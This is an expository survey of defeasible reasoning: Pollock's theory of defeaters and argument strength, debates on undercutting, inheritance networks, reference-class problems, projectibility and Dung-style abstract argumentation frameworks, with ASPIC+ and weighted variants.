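Pollock's solution depends on a difference between the two cases. To attack one colour judgement, we would have to argue that the set contains an error, that the other 9,999 judgements are right, and that this one is therefore wrong. But if the other 9,999 are right, the chance that the set contains an error is only the chance that this judgement is wrong:

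$$P(\text{some error} \mid \text{the other 9,999 are right}) = 0.001.$$

Assuming that the other colour judgements are right undercuts the claim that there is an error, so the attack fails. The judgements have only one status assignment, in which they are all undefeated. In the lottery, by contrast, assuming that the other tickets lose makes it certain that this one wins.

This blocks the sceptic, but it also implies that we are justified in believing that all 10,000 judgements are right. Pollock accepts this, arguing that the 99.99% figure describes such sets in general and doesn't apply to a particular set once each judgement in it is warranted. His own betting argument makes that conclusion hard to accept. A bet that costs one dollar and pays two if there is at least one error is clearly a good bet, but taking it would be irrational if we were justified in believing there are no errors.

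### How strong an argument is

So far all reasons have counted equally, which gives the wrong result when something changes. Suppose an object looks red in the morning and blue in the afternoon. We have a reason to think it is still red, since things usually stay as they are, and a reason to think it is now blue. If these were equally strong, we could not conclude anything about its present colour. Pollock answers that the presumption of persistence weakens with time. If the object has probability ρ of keeping its colour for an hour, the probability that it does so for t hours is ρᵗ. The afternoon observation is therefore the stronger reason, and we conclude that the object has changed colour.

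Under Pollock's weakest-link principle, an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or reason. He rejects the view that strengths combine like probabilities. A hundred independent premises, each with probability 0.99, have only about a 0.37 probability of all being true, but an engineer will happily use a hundred measurements to calculate the size of a girder. For Pollock, deduction from justified beliefs must yield justified beliefs, however many premises it uses. Adams's bound, by contrast, guarantees nothing about a conclusion drawn from a hundred premises with probability 0.99. The engineer example doesn't settle the matter, because engineers also add safety margins in case some measurements are off.

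Pollock also denies that separate reasons for a belief combine to give it stronger support. If Brown tells us that a president has been assassinated and Smith tells us the same, we seem to have a better reason to believe it than either report gives alone. Pollock argues that this is a single new reason, based on how often a claim is true when *two* people assert it. In a community where people back each other up only when they are lying, a second report would make the claim less credible. If we have no such information about the combination, two arguments for a conclusion support it only as strongly as the stronger one does.

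Until 2001, Pollock held that a defeater weaker than the argument it opposed had no effect. He changed his mind because of lotteries in which one ticket is much less likely to win than the others. Suppose ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning in each of two lotteries, and the other tickets in each lottery share the remaining chance equally.

| | 10 tickets | 10,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|
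| Chance that ticket 1 loses | 0.999999 | 0.999999 |
| Chance that any other given ticket loses | about 0.889 | about 0.9999 |

(Pollock's figures for the larger lottery don't add up to 1, so the table uses corrected ones.) The argument that ticket 1 will win assumes that all the other tickets lose, so its weakest link has the probability in the bottom row. The argument that ticket 1 will lose is stronger in both lotteries, but its conclusion seems less secure in the larger one, where the opposing argument is nearly as strong. Pollock therefore proposed that if there is a rebutting argument of strength y against an argument of strength x, the conclusion keeps a strength of x − y, or zero if y is at least as large as x. The subtraction follows from his assumption that strengthening both arguments equally doesn't change the result. The lotteries support the idea that weaker defeaters reduce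 a conclusion's strength, but they don't show that we should calculate the reduction by subtraction.

### Do undercutters need beliefs about sources?

The philosopher Scott Sturgeon has argued since 2014 that Pollock misunderstood undercutting. His *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* (2021) describes a worker who sorts objects on a conveyor belt into two varieties. She thinks she tells them apart by sight, but she actually does it by smell. Someone she trusts then tells her she is having random hallucinations of smell. This gives her a reason to doubt that an object's smell indicates its variety, so by Pollock's definition it undercuts her belief about the object. Sturgeon thinks she should keep the belief, because as far as she can tell it has nothing to do with smell.

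Sturgeon concludes that distrust of a source undercuts a belief only if the person also thinks that the belief rests on that source. A rebutter can defeat a belief even if the person has no view about what the belief rests on. *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification* (Melis 2016) defends a similar view that also covers doubts about how someone formed a belief.

Juan Comesaña objects that Sturgeon's account ignores what a belief is actually based on. If the worker came to distrust her eyesight, the account would imply that her beliefs about the objects were undercut, although none of them rests on sight. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, denies that rebutters and undercutters differ in the way Sturgeon claims. If an undercutter works only when combined with a belief about sources, it is unclear why a rebutter wouldn't need a belief that the opposing evidence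 is equally strong. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, replies that people can weigh evidence without having beliefs about its strength, as young children presumably do.

McGrath thinks Pollock is right about beliefs that we infer from other beliefs. Suppose 87% of the Texans in a poll say they will vote Republican, and a pollster concludes that about 87% of all Texans will. If she learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping coins, she has a reason to doubt the step from the poll to the conclusion. She should give up the conclusion even if she has no beliefs about how she reached it. But the worker on the conveyor belt doesn't infer anything from a premise about smell, so she has no such step to doubt, and the news about her nose matters only if she thinks she is using it. By this reasoning, Pollock's example of the red light works as he described only if we *infer*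 that the vase is red from the way it looks. McGrath suggests that we do this more often than most philosophers suppose.

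## Specificity, reference classes and projectible properties

When two defeasible arguments support opposite conclusions, we need a reason to prefer one. Otherwise Pollock's method defeats both and we have no view, as with Smith and Jones on the rain. The usual reason is specificity, meaning that information about a narrower kind overrides information about a broader kind that contains it. Since Tweety is a penguin, we go by what we know about penguins rather than what we know about birds in general. System Z builds this preference in, but its difficulties are easier to see in a simpler setting.

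### Royal elephants and marine chaplains

An inheritance network is a diagram of links between individuals, kinds and properties. A positive link from "elephant" to "gray" means that elephants are typically gray, and a negative link from "royal elephant" to "gray" means that royal elephants typically aren't. Each chain of links is an argument. If Clyde is a royal elephant, the chain from Clyde to "royal elephant" to "elephant" to "gray" is an argument that he is gray. It has three links, while the argument that he isn't gray has only two, from Clyde to "royal elephant" to "gray". Some early programs used the shorter chain, which gives the right answer here.

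Touretzky, Horty and Thomason (1987), in *A Clash of Intuitions*, explain why this method fails. Suppose someone adds a direct link from Clyde to "elephant". The link is true but redundant, yet the argument that Clyde is gray now takes two links, the same number as the argument that he isn't, and the programs can no longer choose between them. Touretzky's remedy was to ignore the length of the chains. Since a chain leads from Clyde through "royal elephant" to "elephant", royal elephants are the more specific kind, and what we know about them pre-empts what we know about elephants.

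Researchers then disagreed about when pre-emption should apply. Suppose Clyde is also an African elephant, and the network has no separate information about the colour of African elephants. This gives a new argument that he is gray, through "African elephant" and "elephant". On Touretzky's definition, information about royal elephants pre-empts this argument only if some chain from Clyde to "elephant" passes through both "African elephant" and "royal elephant". No chain does, so Clyde's colour is undecided. On Erik Sandewall's 1986 definition, any chain from Clyde through "royal elephant" to "elephant" is enough, so Clyde is not gray. African elephants inherit their grayness only from elephants in general, and Clyde is an exception to the rule that elephants are gray.

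Sandewall's answer seems better for Clyde, but not for every network with the same links. George is both a marine and a chaplain. Marines and chaplains are typically men, men typically drink beer, and chaplains typically don't. The links match those in Clyde's network, so Sandewall's definition implies that George doesn't drink beer. We are much less sure of this, because marines may also differ from other men in whether they drink beer. No rule based only on the links can give a definite answer about Clyde and leave George undecided.

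Touretzky and colleagues point out that we don't know the rate of beer drinking among marines. If it is far higher than the rate of abstention among chaplains, we should expect George to drink beer. We could record this by linking "marine" directly to "beer drinker". That link is redundant for marines in general, since they already inherit beer drinking from men, but it matters for George, whereas the redundant link in the Clyde example had to make no difference.

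Systems also disagree about whether one undecided question should make others undecided. Suppose that pacifists are typically anti-military, that football fans typically aren't, and that Nixon is a football fan as well as a Quaker and a Republican. In a sceptical system that the same three researchers published in 1987, Nixon's pacifism is undecided, so it can't serve as a step in a further argument. The argument from his being a football fan then has no rival, and the system concludes that he is not anti-military. But he may be a pacifist, and if so he may well be anti-military, which seems a good reason to leave that question undecided too.

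### Priorities stated by hand

We can write down the priorities between defaults instead of working them out from a network. Gerhard Brewka did this for default logic in 1994, and Horty developed another version in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). In Horty's version, believing a default's premise triggers the default, and a triggered default defeats any lower-ranked one that supports the opposite conclusion. If we rank the penguin rule above the bird rule, learning that Tweety is a penguin triggers both rules, and the penguin rule defeats the bird rule.

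This takes more work than using specificity, but it covers cases where specificity gives the wrong answer. Suppose a town council permits parking on one street, and a national law bans it on every street of that width. The council's rule is more specific, but the national law prevails because it has more authority.

Sometimes people disagree about the priorities themselves. In Brewka's example, a lender has taken possession of a ship as security for a loan. Under the American Uniform Commercial Code, possession is enough to secure her claim. Under the Ship Mortgage Act, she had to file a document, and she didn't. The code is newer, and newer laws normally override older ones. But the act is federal, and laws of higher authority normally override lower ones. Brewka and Horty both treat these principles as defaults too, so a reasoner can draw conclusions about priorities as it would about anything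 else. In this case the reasoner still needs a rule on whether authority matters more than recency.

Even a complete ranking of the rules doesn't always determine which ones to apply. In one of Horty's puzzles, a captain orders a corporal to turn on the heating in winter, and a major orders him to open the window in winter. A colonel, who outranks them both, orders him to keep the window shut whenever the heating is on. Brewka's 1994 procedure applies the highest-ranked rule available at each step. The colonel's order isn't available until the heating is on, so the procedure applies the major's order first and then the captain's. This leaves the heating on and the window open, which breaks the colonel's order. On Horty's definition, the colonel's order defeats the major's, so the window stays shut.

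### Ten cages of birds

Henry Kyburg had studied similar conflicts in statistics, where the question is which class's frequency to use. Kyburg (1989), in *Beyond Specificity*, describes a room with ten cages. Nine of them each hold one sparrow and two penguins, and the tenth holds 171 sparrows and two penguins. We pick a cage at random and then a bird from that cage. Of the 200 birds in the room, 180 are sparrows, so 90% can fly. But the chance that our bird can fly is only

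$$0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{171}{173} \approx 0.40.$$

Clearly 0.40 is the right figure, but specificity doesn't explain why. For all we know, our bird came from the tenth cage, so we can't place it in a narrower class of the room's birds, most of which can't fly. We prefer 0.40 because it reflects how we picked the bird.

Kyburg also holds that a larger sample should override a smaller one that it contains. In his example, 75% of a sample of 10,000 birds can fly, but only 50% of a sample of 5,000 can. He would use the 75% figure. The principle is sensible, but if the 5,000 birds are part of the 10,000, all the other 5,000 must be able to fly, which should make us doubt that the smaller sample was random. In *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (1988), Kyburg calls his three principles the Subset Principle (specificity), the Bayesian Principle (the cages)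 and the Superset Principle (the samples).

### From a frequency to a single case

Pollock's statistical syllogism connects frequencies with defeasible reasoning. In full, it states that if r is greater than 0.5, then

$$\text{“}c \text{ is a } G \text{, and } \mathrm{prob}(F/G) \ge r\text{”}$$

is a defeasible reason to believe that c is an F, and the reason is stronger the higher r is. Here prob(F/G) is the probability that a G is an F.

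For example, suppose that 90 out of every 100 trains from a station leave on time, so we expect the next train to leave on time. Then we notice that it is snowing. Of those 100 trains, 20 run in snow, and only 12 of the 20 leave on time. Pollock calls this subproperty defeat, in which learning that c is also an H undercuts the inference from G if prob(F/G&H) is lower than prob(F/G). The 90% figure no longer gives us a reason to expect the next train to leave on time, but the 60% figure for snow gives us a new, weaker one. If only 20% of trains left on time in snow, we would have a reason to expect a late train instead.

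Direct inference uses the same information but concludes with a probability. We infer from the 90% figure that this train has a 0.9 chance of leaving on time, and we revise this to 0.6 after noticing the snow. A narrower class defeats a direct inference whether its rate is lower or higher than that of the broader class.

Philosophers have preferred narrower classes since at least John Venn in 1866, often without giving an argument. One argument is that narrower classes make our predictions more accurate on average. Score each prediction by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting 1 for a punctual train and 0 for a late one. If we predict 0.9 for every train, the average score is 0.09. Of the 80 trains that don't run in snow, 78 leave on time, a rate of 0.975. If we predict 0.6 in snow and 0.975 otherwise, the average is

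$$0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.975 \times 0.025 = 0.0675,$$

and lower is better. This argument assumes that we know the narrower rates exactly. In practice, the narrower the class, the less data we usually have about it.

### The reference class problem

Suppose 70% of the nurses in a town own a car, but only 20% of the people who live in the town centre do. Ana is a nurse who lives in the centre, and nobody has data on nurses who live there. How likely is she to own a car?

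Neither class contains the other, so specificity doesn't help, and the two rates put no limits on the answer. Suppose the town has 1,000 nurses and 5,000 people living in the centre, with 100 people in both groups. Both overall rates could be as stated whether all 100 own cars or none do. This is the reference class problem. Anyone belongs to many classes with different rates, and we have to decide which rate to use.

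Kyburg gives each class an interval for its rate instead of a single number. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (1991), in *A Modification to Evidential Probability*, define two intervals as conflicting if neither contains the other. In outline, Kyburg's rules are:

1. If two intervals conflict and one class is part of the other, ignore the broader class.
2. If no conflicts remain, use the narrowest interval.

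For Ana, the intervals are [0.7, 0.7] and [0.2, 0.2]. They conflict, and neither class is part of the other, so the rules don't determine which to use. Answering "somewhere from 0 to 1" would be useless. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 1986) discusses a first computer implementation of Kyburg's rules. Loui settled such conflicts by building new classes from combinations of the old ones. Kyburg accepted this for a while, then found counterexamples. In 1991 he proposed using the narrowest interval that covers the conflicting ones, which for Ana is [0.2, 0.7].

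When there are more than two classes, a vague piece of evidence can widen this interval unnecessarily. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg's example is a hungry agent that has found some berries:

| The berries are | Share of such berries that were good to eat |
|---|---|
| red | 70–90% |
| from this region | 70–75% |
| soft | 35–45% |
| picked on a rainy day | 30–50% |

Kyburg's 1991 method gives 30–90%. But the figure for red berries is a vaguer version of the regional figure, and the figure for rainy days is a vaguer version of the figure for soft berries. The modified method ignores the vaguer figure in each pair and gives 35–75%.

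Kyburg's second rule has its own problem, which is that a single observation can change the estimate too much. Suppose that 50–52% of patients recover from a disease, and we have data on only ten patients with a rare variant. If two of the ten recovered, the usual 95% confidence interval for the variant is about 3–56%. This contains 50–52%, so we use 50–52% and the ten patients make no difference. If only one had recovered, the interval would be about 0–45%, which conflicts with 50–52%, so we would use only the data on the variant. *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (2017) also argues that the later rules Kyburg wrote with Choh Man Teng lead to unreasonable probabilities. It proposes starting from a prior distribution and updating it on the data from the narrowest class, so that the estimate changes gradually.

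Bacchus, Grove and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, object to looking for a single right class at all. When neither class is better than the other, they argue, we should combine the two rates. Pollock came to a similar view. In *Probable Probabilities*, he gives a formula for the rate in the overlap when one class has rate r, the other has rate s, and the whole population has rate a:

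$$Y(r,s:a) = \frac{rs(1-a)}{a(1-r-s)+rs}.$$

Pollock's argument is that if the groups are large, nearly all the ways of choosing them with these rates make the rate in the overlap close to Y. The result depends heavily on how common cars are in the town as a whole:

| Share of the whole town that owns a car | Estimate for Ana |
|---|---|
| 10% | 84% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 80% | 13% |

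If only 10% of the town own a car, being a nurse and living in the centre both make Ana more likely than average to own one, so Pollock's estimate is higher than either rate. If 80% own one, both facts make her less likely to, and the estimate is lower than either rate. Kyburg's interval of 0.2 to 0.7 excludes both estimates. But Pollock's formula relies on the assumption that nurses are as likely as others to live in the centre, both among car owners and among people without cars. If nurses who can't drive tend to live in the centre to be near the hospital, the estimate is too high. Maximum entropy also combines the rates of overlapping classes.

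### A problem for every kind of probability

People often treat the reference class problem as a difficulty only for frequentists, who define probabilities as frequencies. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it affects every account of probability that can guide our decisions:

- On the classical account, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens, so it depends on how we divide up the cases.
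- On the propensity account, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, so it depends on which features we count as part of the set-up. A coin's tendency to land heads may change if we include the force of the toss.
- On the logical account, it is the degree to which some evidence supports a claim, so it depends on which evidence we use.
- On the subjective account, it is a person's degree of belief. If any consistent set of beliefs is allowed, no reference class is needed, but Ana's neighbour may then be 99% sure that she owns a car for no reason. If we require beliefs to match known frequencies, we have to decide which frequencies.

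Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. A probability of 0.7 given that Ana is a nurse doesn't contradict one of 0.2 given that she lives in the centre. The mistake is to look for a probability that isn't relative to anything. This explains what probabilities are, but we still have to decide which one to act on. A Bayesian would say to use all our evidence, which means the probability given that Ana is a nurse *and* lives in the centre. We have no data on that probability, so our estimate of it depends on prior assumptions such as Pollock's.

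*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem when we make predictions about many people at once, though they can't solve it for one individual. For example, if two models disagree about thousands of people, we can treat those people as a reference class and check which model was more accurate for them. For a heuristic explanation, the input distribution fixes the reference class in advance, because the estimate is an average over that distribution. The problem returns if someone uses the average to predict the network's behavior on a particular input.

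### Which properties can we generalise from?

The statistical syllogism also fails if it can use any property we can describe. Pollock's example is a giant tortoise called Herman. Since there are far more birds than giant tortoises, most things that are *either birds or giant tortoises* can fly. Herman is one of these things, so we seem to have a reason to believe he can fly.

If we know that tortoises don't fly, subproperty defeat blocks the inference that a tortoise can fly. But suppose an island has 9,900 birds, of which 9,500 can fly, and 100 animals of a species that nobody has studied. At least 95% of the animals that are either birds or members of the new species can fly. By the statistical syllogism, we should expect any member of the new species to fly, although we have no evidence about that species. Nothing we know defeats this conclusion, so the mistake must be in the inference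 itself.

Arbitrary classes can also defeat good inferences. Suppose Tweety is one of the island's birds, so Tweety can probably fly. Tweety also belongs to the class of birds that either can't fly or are Tweety. This class is narrower than the class of birds, and at most one of its 400 or so members can fly, so by subproperty defeat we should stop expecting Tweety to fly. The same construction works against every statistical syllogism. Someone could also use it against a heuristic explanation, by collecting the inputs on which a network behaves oddly and presenting them as structure that the estimate missed.

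Pollock therefore requires F to be projectible with respect to G, which roughly means that seeing some Gs that are F gives us a reason to expect other Gs to be F. The term comes from Nelson Goodman, who showed in the 1950s how hard it is to define. Something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we generalise from "green", we expect emeralds first examined after 2050 to be green, but if we generalise from "grue", we expect them to be blue.

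Banning properties defined with "or" doesn't solve the problem, because any property can be defined that way. A bird, for example, is either a male bird or a bird that isn't male. Banning definitions that mention a date, as the definition of "grue" does, doesn't work either. Call something "bleen" if it is blue and someone first examines it before 2050, or green and nobody does. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would define "green" as "grue if first examined before 2050, and bleen otherwise". A test based on how a definition is written therefore gives different results in different languages.

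Goodman's answer was to prefer properties that people have successfully generalised from in the past. This depends on the history of our language, and it doesn't explain why the properties we have used are the right ones. W. V. Quine appealed instead to natural kinds, but we then need a way to recognise a natural kind. Philosophers have not agreed on any formal test for projectibility, and Pollock used the idea without claiming to have one. In practice, we judge it from what we know about the subject. Birds share an anatomy that explains why most of them can fly, so one bird is evidence about another. We know of nothing similar that connects birds with an unstudied species on the same island.

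## Abstract argumentation frameworks

Pollock's inference graphs show what each argument rests on and what defeats it. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, represents only the defeats. It defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation of attack between them. The theory leaves out the content of the arguments and why one attacks another, so we can draw any framework as a graph with an arrow for each attack.

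Dung took his guiding principle from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". In his example, two people from countries at war argue about who is blocking negotiations:

1. She says that her government can't negotiate with his because his doesn't recognise hers.
2. He replies that hers doesn't recognise his either.
3. She answers that his is a terrorist government.

Arguments 1 and 2 attack each other, since each blames the other side. In argument 3, the first speaker attacks argument 2 by justifying her government's refusal. The second speaker has no reply, so arguments 1 and 3 stand.

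### Sets of arguments that stand together

A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. Dung uses this idea to define several kinds of set:

| A set is | if |
|---|---|
| conflict-free | none of its members attacks a member |
| admissible | it is conflict-free and defends all its members |
| complete | it is admissible and contains every argument it defends |
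| grounded | it is the smallest complete set |
| preferred | it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it |
| stable | it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it |

Every framework has exactly one grounded set and at least one preferred set. Every stable set is preferred, but some frameworks have no stable set.

Let F(S) be the set of arguments that S defends. In a finite graph, we can find the grounded set by starting with the empty set and applying F until the set stops changing. In the quarrel above, only argument 3 has no attackers, so F(∅) = {3}. Argument 3 attacks argument 2, the only attacker of argument 1, so F({3}) = {1, 3}. Applying F again adds nothing, so the grounded set is {1, 3}.

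The definitions give different answers when a conflict has no winner. The following case extends an example by Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* (2002):

- a: Brigt Rykkje was born in the Netherlands, so he is Dutch, so he likes skating.
- b: He has a Norwegian name, so he is Norwegian, so he likes skating.
- c: Most people don't like skating, so he doesn't, and a trip to the rink would bore him.
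- d: He enjoys days out, so he will enjoy Saturday's trip to the rink.

If nobody is both Dutch and Norwegian, a and b attack each other. Both attack c, because information about a nationality is more specific than information about people in general, and c attacks d:

$$a \leftrightarrows b, \qquad a \to c, \qquad b \to c, \qquad c \to d.$$

Every argument here has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded set is empty. But a attacks its only attacker, b, so {a} is admissible. Since a also attacks c, it defends d, which makes {a, d} admissible too. We can't add b or c without a conflict, so {a, d} is preferred. By the same reasoning, so is {b, d}. Each set attacks every argument outside it, so both are also stable.

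### Floating conclusions

A sceptic could respond to this graph in three ways:

- Someone who accepts only the grounded set has no view about Rykkje or the trip.
- Someone who accepts the arguments in every preferred set accepts d, and expects him to enjoy the trip.
- Someone who accepts the conclusions that every preferred set supports also concludes that he likes skating. One set supports this through a and the other through b.

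David Makinson and Karl Schlechta called a conclusion like "he likes skating" a floating conclusion, because different, conflicting arguments support it in different sets. For years most researchers assumed that a sceptic should accept floating conclusions. Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, challenged this with a story about a woman (Horty himself, in the original) who wants to buy a yacht. Her parents are dying, and each has half a million dollars to leave. She wants to put down a large deposit on the yacht, which she will lose unless she inherits from at least one parent. Her brother writes that he will inherit their father's money and the woman will inherit their mother's. Her sister writes that she herself will inherit their mother's money and the woman will inherit their father's. Both siblings are extremely reliable, and both reports imply that the woman will inherit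 half a million dollars.

Most people Horty asked were suspicious of that conclusion. One sibling must be wrong, so perhaps both are, in which case she will inherit nothing. Anyone who accepts a floating conclusion assumes that one of the competing sets is right, and Horty sees no reason why a sceptic must assume this. He also notes that default logic as it stands can't exclude floating conclusions, because its extensions contain conclusions but not the arguments for them. Adding the arguments to the extensions would be easy, but he finds it harder to see how circumscription could avoid floating conclusions.

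Prakken replies that the story contains an unstated undercutter. When two witnesses contradict each other, we have a reason to doubt both. If we add this as a rule, neither report supports its conclusion, so there is no floating conclusion to reject. But the conflict between Rykkje's name and birthplace doesn't make either kind of evidence less reliable in general, so Prakken would accept that Rykkje likes skating.

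A calculation supports Prakken's diagnosis. Suppose the woman is initially equally likely to inherit from both parents, from only her mother, from only her father, or from neither. Each sibling is right 99% of the time, and errors are spread evenly over the three wrong answers. In one version, the siblings' errors are independent. In the other, there is also a 1% chance that the parents misled both siblings, in which case each report is a random guess.

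| Chance that she inherits nothing | After the brother's report | After both reports |
|---|---|---|
| independent errors | 0.33% | 0.17% |
| parents may have misled both | 0.6% | 7% |

The sister's report contradicts the brother's, but it still makes the inheritance more certain if their errors are independent. If the errors can have a common cause, the contradiction is evidence of that cause, and the woman should keep her deposit.

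*On Floating Conclusions* (Schuster, Broersen and Prakken, 2023) proposes accepting floating conclusions by default, but making an exception if the conflict discredits the sources or if there is a plausible compromise between the conflicting claims from which the shared conclusion doesn't follow.

| Conflicting evidence | Shared conclusion | Accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mary's husband lives in Toronto, but she works in Vancouver | she lives in one of the two cities | yes, they are too far apart for a home in between |
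| Carol works in College Park, Maryland, and her husband in Alexandria, Virginia | she lives in one of the two cities | no, they may live in Washington, which is in between |
| Anna says that a cup is red, and Ben says that it is yellow | its colour has a longer wavelength than blue | yes, this is also true of orange |
| the same | it is a primary colour | no, it may be orange |
| one witness says that Peter killed the victim with a knife, and another says with a gun | Peter killed the victim | no, the conflict discredits both witnesses |

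Schuster and her co-authors checked these verdicts only informally, mostly with academics. They also describe a case whose outcome depends on the legal system. Police find stolen jewellery in a man's car, and he must have either stolen it or bought it from a thief. By their account, German courts can convict him of whichever crime carries the lighter penalty, but Dutch courts can't convict him without evidence of which crime he committed.

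Rejecting every contested argument at once also avoids floating conclusions, but it can allow other conclusions that aren't justified. The 1987 sceptical system described earlier did this, and so concluded that Nixon, the football fan, was not anti-military, when it should have left the question open. Makinson and Schlechta call the discarded argument a zombie, because we don't accept it but it should still be able to block other arguments. In Dung's framework a contested argument keeps its attacks, so the grounded set leaves this question undecided.

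### Odd cycles

Pollock's three people who call one another unreliable form a cycle of attacks with an odd length. Dung's version is a love triangle. Pat loves Quinn, Quinn loves Robin and Robin loves Pat. Treat each possible marriage as an argument, which attacks another marriage if someone in both would prefer it:

$$\text{Quinn–Robin} \to \text{Pat–Quinn} \to \text{Robin–Pat} \to \text{Quinn–Robin}.$$

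Any two of these marriages conflict, so a conflict-free set contains at most one. But each marriage attacks only one of the other two, so no conflict-free set attacks everything outside it, which means there is no stable set. No marriage defends itself against its attacker either, so the empty set is the only preferred set. Etherington's three semi-normal defaults have the same structure. He could not think of a natural situation that fitted them, but the love triangle seems to be one.

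Dung disagreed with some researchers who held that a theory without a stable set must contain a bug. He argued that nothing is wrong with the description of the triangle and that the problem lies in the situation itself. If we add a couple who love each other, their marriage is the only member of the preferred set, so we can still draw conclusions about them despite the triangle. His theorems also imply that every finite graph with no odd cycles has a stable set.

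### Default logic, logic programs and Pollock's theory

Dung showed that several earlier systems are instances of his framework. To translate a default theory, he defines an argument as a conclusion together with the justifications used to reach it. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's justifications. The stable sets of the resulting framework correspond exactly to Reiter's extensions.

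The default true : p / ¬p becomes an argument that attacks itself, which explains why the default theory has no extension. If we add an unrelated fact, q, the theory still has no extension under Reiter's definition, but the framework has a preferred set that contains the argument for q. Dung therefore thought that preferred sets matched the intended meaning of defaults better than Reiter's definition did.

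Dung proved a similar result for logic programs. A program's stable models correspond to the stable sets of a suitable framework. The framework's grounded set corresponds to the program's well-founded model, which, unlike a stable model, may leave some atoms undecided.

Dung analyzed an early version of Pollock's theory, which evaluates arguments in levels. All arguments are in at level 0. At each later level, an argument is in if no argument that was in at the previous level attacks it. Pollock accepted the arguments that are in at every level from some point on. Dung proved that these arguments all belong to the grounded set, and that they make up all of it if every argument has finitely many attackers. Pollock's later method of status assignments behaves more like preferred sets. In the skating example, it would label d undefeated in both assignments.

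### Putting the structure back

Dung's definitions specify which arguments to accept once we have a graph, but not how to build the graph. *Rationality Postulates*, a survey by Martin Caminada, describes the arguments as "abstract, not atomic", meaning that they have an internal structure which the framework leaves out.

ASPIC+, which Prakken and others developed from an earlier European project, generates the graph from premises and rules. Some premises are certain and others are open to question. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion, while a defeasible rule only creates a presumption. Suppose someone argues that Leo's thermometer read 39°C, so he has a fever. Both of Pollock's kinds of defeater can attack this argument. A doctor's finding that Leo has no fever rebuts it, and the news that he had just dipped the thermometer in hot tea undercuts it. ASPIC+ also allows undermining, an attack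 on a premise, which Pollock's theory did not allow. Evidence that the thermometer actually read 36°C would undermine the argument. ASPIC+ can rank arguments, so that a rebuttal fails if it is weaker than its target.

Once arguments have structure, we can check whether the accepted conclusions make sense together. Caminada and Amgoud (2005), in *An Axiomatic Account of Formal Argumentation*, found that many straightforward ways of building Dung's graphs from rules gave very unintuitive results. Their later paper *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms* (2007) develops the requirements that any such system should meet, known as rationality postulates. For each set of arguments that the system accepts:

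- Direct consistency: the conclusions never include both a sentence and its negation.
- Closure: the conclusions include everything that follows from them by strict rules.
- Indirect consistency: applying the strict rules to the conclusions never produces a contradiction.

A small system can satisfy direct consistency and still violate the other two. Suppose Kim lives in Leeds and her office is in York. Her coat is on its hook, so she is presumably at home. Her car is gone, so she is presumably at the office. There are two strict rules: if she is at home she is in Leeds, and if she is at the office she is not in Leeds. This gives four arguments:

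1. Her coat is on its hook, so she is at home.
2. Her car is gone, so she is at the office.
3. Her coat is on its hook, so she is at home, so she is in Leeds.
4. Her car is gone, so she is at the office, so she is not in Leeds.

Suppose two arguments attack each other only when one conclusion is the negation of the other. Arguments 3 and 4 then attack each other, but nothing attacks 1 or 2, so the grounded set is {1, 2}. We would conclude that Kim is both at home and at the office, but draw no conclusion about whether she is in Leeds. This violates closure, because being at home strictly implies being in Leeds. It also violates indirect consistency, because applying the strict rules to these conclusions produces a contradiction.

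The usual repair is to add the contrapositive of each strict rule and to allow attacks on any defeasible step within an argument. We can then infer that she is not at home from "she is not in Leeds". This extends argument 4 into an attack on argument 1, and argument 3 similarly extends into an attack on argument 2. The grounded set then contains neither location, and there are two preferred sets, one for each location. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018) shows that a version of ASPIC+ with ranked arguments also satisfies the postulates under some assumptions.

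### Arguments with strengths

In all these systems, an argument is either in a set or out of it. This suits heuristic explanations poorly, because pointing out a missed correlation usually adjusts the estimate instead of cancelling it. Bipolar frameworks extend Dung's graphs by letting arguments support one another as well as attack. Weighted frameworks put numbers on the arguments or the arrows, and with weighted arrows such a graph can reproduce a neural network.

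One common formula, known as DF-QuAD, gives each argument a base score τ between 0 and 1, which is its strength before we consider any other arguments. If its supporters have strengths s₁, s₂, … and its attackers have strengths a₁, a₂, …, we first combine each group:

$$S = 1 - \prod_i (1 - s_i), \qquad A = 1 - \prod_j (1 - a_j).$$

The argument's new strength is then

$$\begin{cases} \tau + (1-\tau)(S - A) & \text{if } S \ge A,\\ \tau - \tau(A - S) & \text{if } A > S. \end{cases}$$

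Suppose all four skating arguments have a base score of 0.5. Since a and b attack each other, we update them repeatedly until they settle, at 1/3 each. Together they attack c with a strength of 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, which reduces c to 2/9, or about 0.22. With c as its only attacker, d falls to about 0.39. If Rykkje's friend says that he is looking forward to the trip, and we count this as a supporter with strength 0.5, d rises to

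$$0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.5 - 0.22) = 0.64.$$

The updates don't always settle. If a and b both have base scores of 1 and we update them together starting from 1, they both drop to 0, return to 1, and repeat this forever.

The formula for S and A would be right for probabilities if the arguments in each group were independent. But a and b exclude each other, so if each had a probability of 1/3, the chance that one of them was right would be 2/3, while the formula gives 5/9. The formula would also count a second friend as extra support even if that friend was only repeating the first. It is unclear what a strength of 0.64 measures, since nothing that happens on Saturday could show that it should have been 0.5. By contrast, we can check a heuristic estimate of a network's average output by running the network on a large sample of inputs.

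## Maximum entropy and the presumption of independence

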